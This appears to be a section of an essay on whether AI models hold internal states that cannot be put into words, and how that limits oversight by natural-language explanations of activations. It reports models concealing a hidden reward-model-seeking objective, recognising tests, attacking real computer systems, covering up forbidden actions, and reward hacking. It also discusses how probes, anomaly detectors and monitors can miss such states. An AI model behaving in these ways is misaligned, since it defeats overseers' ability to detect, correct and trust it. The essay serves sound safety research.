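Even the last result wouldn't prove that the state is inexpressible, because an experiment can't test every text of usable length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^2,588 texts of 500 tokens alone. An experiment might try a few thousand, all written by people or explainers with blind spots. Many failures could still make inexpressibility the best available explanation, especially if the same explainers and readers had succeeded with planted states of similar complexity.

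## What a ceiling would mean for oversight

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could finish a test for inexpressible states. Anthropic already reads NLA explanations when it checks new models, and this can be useful even if some states are inexpressible. But a principled ceiling would make reassuring explanations weaker evidence, and would affect worrying ones much less.

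### What Anthropic's audits rely on

Explanation-based oversight means judging whether a model is safe by reading verbal accounts of its internal states. If an explanation mentions something worrying, overseers infer that the model probably represents it. They may also infer that the model represents nothing worrying if hundreds of explanations mention nothing of the kind.

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so passing the test is weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the NLA explain the activations there,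 and had a grader model look for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader found at least one reference. More than 5 percent of transcripts met this standard on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output.

The same procedure flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Since nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, the researchers also changed things that should affect that belief. They computed a vector from a prompt saying the model was being tested. Adding this vector to the model's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to look more like ordinary requests lowered the rate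 or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested, though several of the differences were within noise. These checks support comparing rates between evaluations, but a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time, because the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers read.

Another audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective that the researchers already knew. The objective was to do whatever Claude believed a reward model, a system that scores responses during training, would rate highly. Claude's training data included documents about an invented research paper listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find the root cause of this behavior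 with only an NLA and the ability to talk to the model. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of generic text did not reliably help.

The NLA's training text did not include the invented paper, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held traces of the paper. Its explanations are good evidence that the audited model knew about the paper, but weaker evidence that the model used that knowledge when writing the recipe. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it found the invented paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave no advantage.

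### Silence and positive findings

In both audits, NLA explanations sometimes omitted an idea that was present in the model. On the blackmail test, the explanations mentioned suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 itself did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, but even the explanations of tokens next to the model's stated suspicion didn't mention it. In the hidden-objective audit, an NLA that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named particular biases but never reward-model bias, the idea that connected them. An auditor who had only that NLA would have missed the root cause. Both ideas are easy to put into words, so even if there is no ceiling, the absence of a warning sign from the explanations is weak evidence of safety.

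Positive findings are easier to use because researchers can check them in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to look for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Their conclusion then no longer depended on the NLA.

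Other evidence may confirm only part of an explanation. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Explanations of the model's internal states suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and also referred to deception. A separate analysis of which features influenced the output confirmed that the model had calculated the answer earlier. The references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers took them to mean that it had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

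The effect of a ceiling on each kind of result follows from Bayes' theorem. Let p be the share of models with a dangerous internal state, s the chance that explanations reveal such a state, and f the chance of a false alarm. Then

P(danger | silence) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10 percent of models are dangerous, and explanations raise an alarm for 90 percent of dangerous models and 4 percent of safe ones. A model whose explanations raise no alarm then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous states were inexpressible and the explanations never hinted at them, explanations would raise an alarm for only 45 percent of dangerous models. The chance that a model with no alarm is dangerous would rise to about 6 percent, and the chance that an alarm is genuine would fall from 71 to 56 percent. An independent check could make up most of the loss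 in the reliability of alarms. If the check confirms 80 percent of genuine alarms and 10 percent of false ones, a confirmed alarm is genuine 91 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent without a ceiling.

If an explainer can describe a state but sometimes omits it, overseers can reduce the risk of missing it by reading explanations at more tokens. If the explainer had an independent 10 percent chance of mentioning the state at each token, reading the explanations at 50 tokens would reveal it 99.5 percent of the time. Neither more reading nor a better explainer would make an inexpressible state understandable. Such a state might still lead to a vague remark that made someone look closer, so the worst case is that explanations never hint at it. But an NLA writes an explanation whatever the activation contains. If it couldn't describe a state, it would still write true remarks about the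 text's topic and grammar, or perhaps use a familiar label that fitted badly, so readers would see no gap.

### Whether overseers need to understand the whole state

A ceiling would matter much less if overseers never needed to understand the states above it. Overseers want to know whether a model is deceiving someone, intends harm or is about to cause it. Deception, harm and intent are human concepts, so on this view overseers need words only for the answers to these questions and don't have to understand the rest of the model's internal state.

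*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes a similar argument about an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, even though the footage looks fine.

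The overseers need only an answer to a plain question, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works or what else is happening inside the predictor. An event notice by Gerlach, also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, summarizes a talk Christiano was to give. He was to argue that getting models to reveal such knowledge would go much of the way toward safe deployment, even if it were possible only where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it.

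A plain question can have an answer even when the model's own concepts are strange. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and its overseers each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which. The overseers have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation then requires a function for each human variable Hᵢ:

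Hᵢ = fᵢ(the predictor's variables)

To locate the diamond, the function checks each point until it finds the diamond, then picks the human description that covers that point. It doesn't need a human description of each of the predictor's variables. The diamond question would still have an answer even if X, which is what Pierucci and colleagues call the set of distinctions that match no human concept, were large.

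The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Much of the current discussion about translating models' concepts into human ones comes from that work, although Christiano and colleagues say that many researchers had raised similar problems over the previous decade. They see their main contribution as a more precise account of the problem and of possible solutions.

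### What the model knows and what a person would believe

Even if the right function exists, training may not find it. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter" to the SmartVault, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People train it on easy cases, where a weak AI controls the vault and anyone can see what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly when the plans are too complicated to follow.

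Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred, by applying the functions fᵢ to it. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers are the same as long as people understand what happened. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel training cases, the human simulator even scores better in training, because it reproduces their mistakes.

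Today's explainers face a similar problem, because good scores on answers that researchers can check don't show that an explainer will describe a model's representations accurately when they can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that in such cases an NLA may be more trustworthy than the model's own answer about whether it suspected a test. The model could answer dishonestly, or reread the whole transcript and find clues it had missed the first time. An NLA gets only a single activation and is trained to describe it fully. But a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the description is faithful.

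The argument that safety questions can be expressed in language also applies more clearly to whether a diamond is still in the vault than to whether a model is being deceptive. Christiano and colleagues chose camera tampering partly because it is an objective fact about the outside world, which they contrast with claims about what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". Overseers who ask about intent are assuming that the model's internal states divide up roughly as human psychological states do. If they don't, the question may have no definite answer, but an explainer could still give a fluent reply.

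### Causes that don't follow human categories

Pierucci and colleagues press this objection. Evaluators test for deception, power seeking, self-preservation and other dangers that people can already describe. These terms may describe a model's behavior well, but the internal causes of the behavior may not divide along the same lines. A model's choice might depend on one representation that combines how closely people are watching, what tools are available, how uncertain the model is and how near the task is to completion. They write the process as

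(o, h, c) → ξ → a

where o is what the agent observes, h its prior internal state, c the surrounding context and a its action. The variable ξ carries the distinction that decides the action and may match no human concept. They call the resulting problem "construct completeness": whether the list of dangers that people test for includes everything in the model that matters to its behavior.

Suppose an agent deletes a log because of an internal state that can't be put into words. If an overseer asks whether the agent intended to deceive anyone, the true answer might be no, since nothing in the agent corresponds to that intention. The overseer would still be wrong to feel reassured, because the answer doesn't explain why the agent deleted the log.

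Pierucci and colleagues have no confirmed example, but they argue that even evaluation awareness may not be a single thing. According to the studies they review, a model can detect a test without changing its behavior. Detection and behavior change can also both vary partly independently of whether researchers can find a representation of the difference between tests and real use that they can steer. A mistaken belief also doesn't fully explain why Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems that it had called a simulation, since making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks.

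These cases show that a familiar category can be too coarse, but a finer description in ordinary words may be enough. In a related incident, another Claude model concluded that it was dealing with a simulated copy of the entire internet. Anthropic described this, in terms anyone can understand, as reasoning biased toward a conclusion that let the model continue its task.

The objection also doesn't prevent overseers from asking about outcomes in human terms, whatever ξ may be. For example, they can ask whether the agent will delete the log when nobody is watching. However, an activation from one conversation may contain little information about what the model would do in another, as the experiments on hints and prompt edits suggest. Pierucci and colleagues' point is therefore strongest when overseers want to predict behavior in new circumstances, which requires knowing what causes it. It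 is weaker for facts the model has already worked out, such as where the diamond is. Pierucci and colleagues call the familiar categories indispensable, but want researchers to search for other causes as well.

### Oversight without a verbal account

Overseers can monitor a state that nobody can explain, because finding a state doesn't require understanding it. Training a probe requires only examples that people can sort. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Probes can detect this signal in real time and at scale, whereas NLAs take far too much compute to run on every token of a large training run.

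The labels for such a probe describe behavior, so it could detect an inexpressible state if that state accompanied behavior people recognize as cheating. But if nobody can say what the probe detects, overseers can't tell from the signal whether an unexpected alarm is an error or a kind of cheating they hadn't thought of. They also couldn't judge whether the signal was still a warning sign on a new kind of task, as with the imaginary feature brelt. There would be no labels for a danger that nobody has recognized.

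Some detectors need no labeled examples but still depend on words. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose single neurons to detect harmful text, using automated descriptions of each neuron, the passages that activated it most and the words it promoted. The neurons generally did better than keyword or text-similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. An auditor would struggle to choose a neuron this way if its description were uninformative.

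Anomaly detection requires neither labels nor descriptions. One common method records the mean μ and covariance Σ of activations during normal use, then scores each new activation h by its distance from the mean, adjusted for how much activations usually vary in each direction:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A high anomaly score means only that the activation is unusual. If overseers flag the most unusual 0.1 percent of a million activations, they get a thousand alarms, many of which may come from rare languages or odd formatting. They could discard most of these quickly if they had a verbal account of each activation, but otherwise they have to judge each alarm from the surrounding text and the model's behavior, or treat all of them as equally serious. A dangerous state would also get a low score if it occurred often during the period assumed to be normal.

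Causal interventions can show that an unexplained state matters. Pierucci and colleagues compare the distribution of some outcome Y when researchers change an internal variable Z by an amount δ with its distribution when they leave Z at its usual value z:

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

The "do" means that researchers set Z themselves. The outcome Y need not mean anything to people, and could be whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". But researchers have to choose Y before they can measure it, which is harder if they don't know what the state represents. A state that had no effect on refusals might still affect how the model uses its tools. Removing a state is also difficult, because setting Z to zero doesn't necessarily make the state absent. Researchers need a justified replacement value, which is harder to find when nobody knows what Z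 stands for. They could conclude that an intervention reduced a particular harm in the situations they tested, but they would not know what else it had changed.

Behavioral tests don't require reading internal states. They can show whether an agent did something harmful in the situations tested. To apply the result to other situations, overseers have to assume that whatever caused the behavior will work the same way there, and an explanation of the cause would help them judge this. The assumption can fail if a model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers could measure and adjust evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 because they had a name for it and could write a prompt that expressed it. If a model distinguished tests from real use by a cue that nobody could describe, evaluators with comparable records of both could still find that its behavior differed,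 but they would not know how to write a test without the cue.

Test results can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge it still contains. Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in models trained to forget cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested lowered the models' scores but appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. From the scores alone, an evaluator could conclude that a model now answered those questions badly, but not that it had lost the information.

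### Where practice stands

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward reading activations as text, even though the methods are imperfect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had aimed to understand a network fully by breaking it into components and working out how they interact. This has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A Google DeepMind team made a similar change a year earlier. A talk about that change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, names Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence on the decision.

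Models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a verbal explanation can address that more directly than a probe score can.

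Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. It warns that many techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

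False claims, badly chosen layers and unread tokens are enough to explain this unreliability, so it is not evidence of a principled ceiling. Better tools could reduce all three. If there were also a ceiling, and some of the states that could not be put into words affected safety, then even with better monitors, overseers would need other evidence before treating the absence of warnings as a sign that a model was safe.
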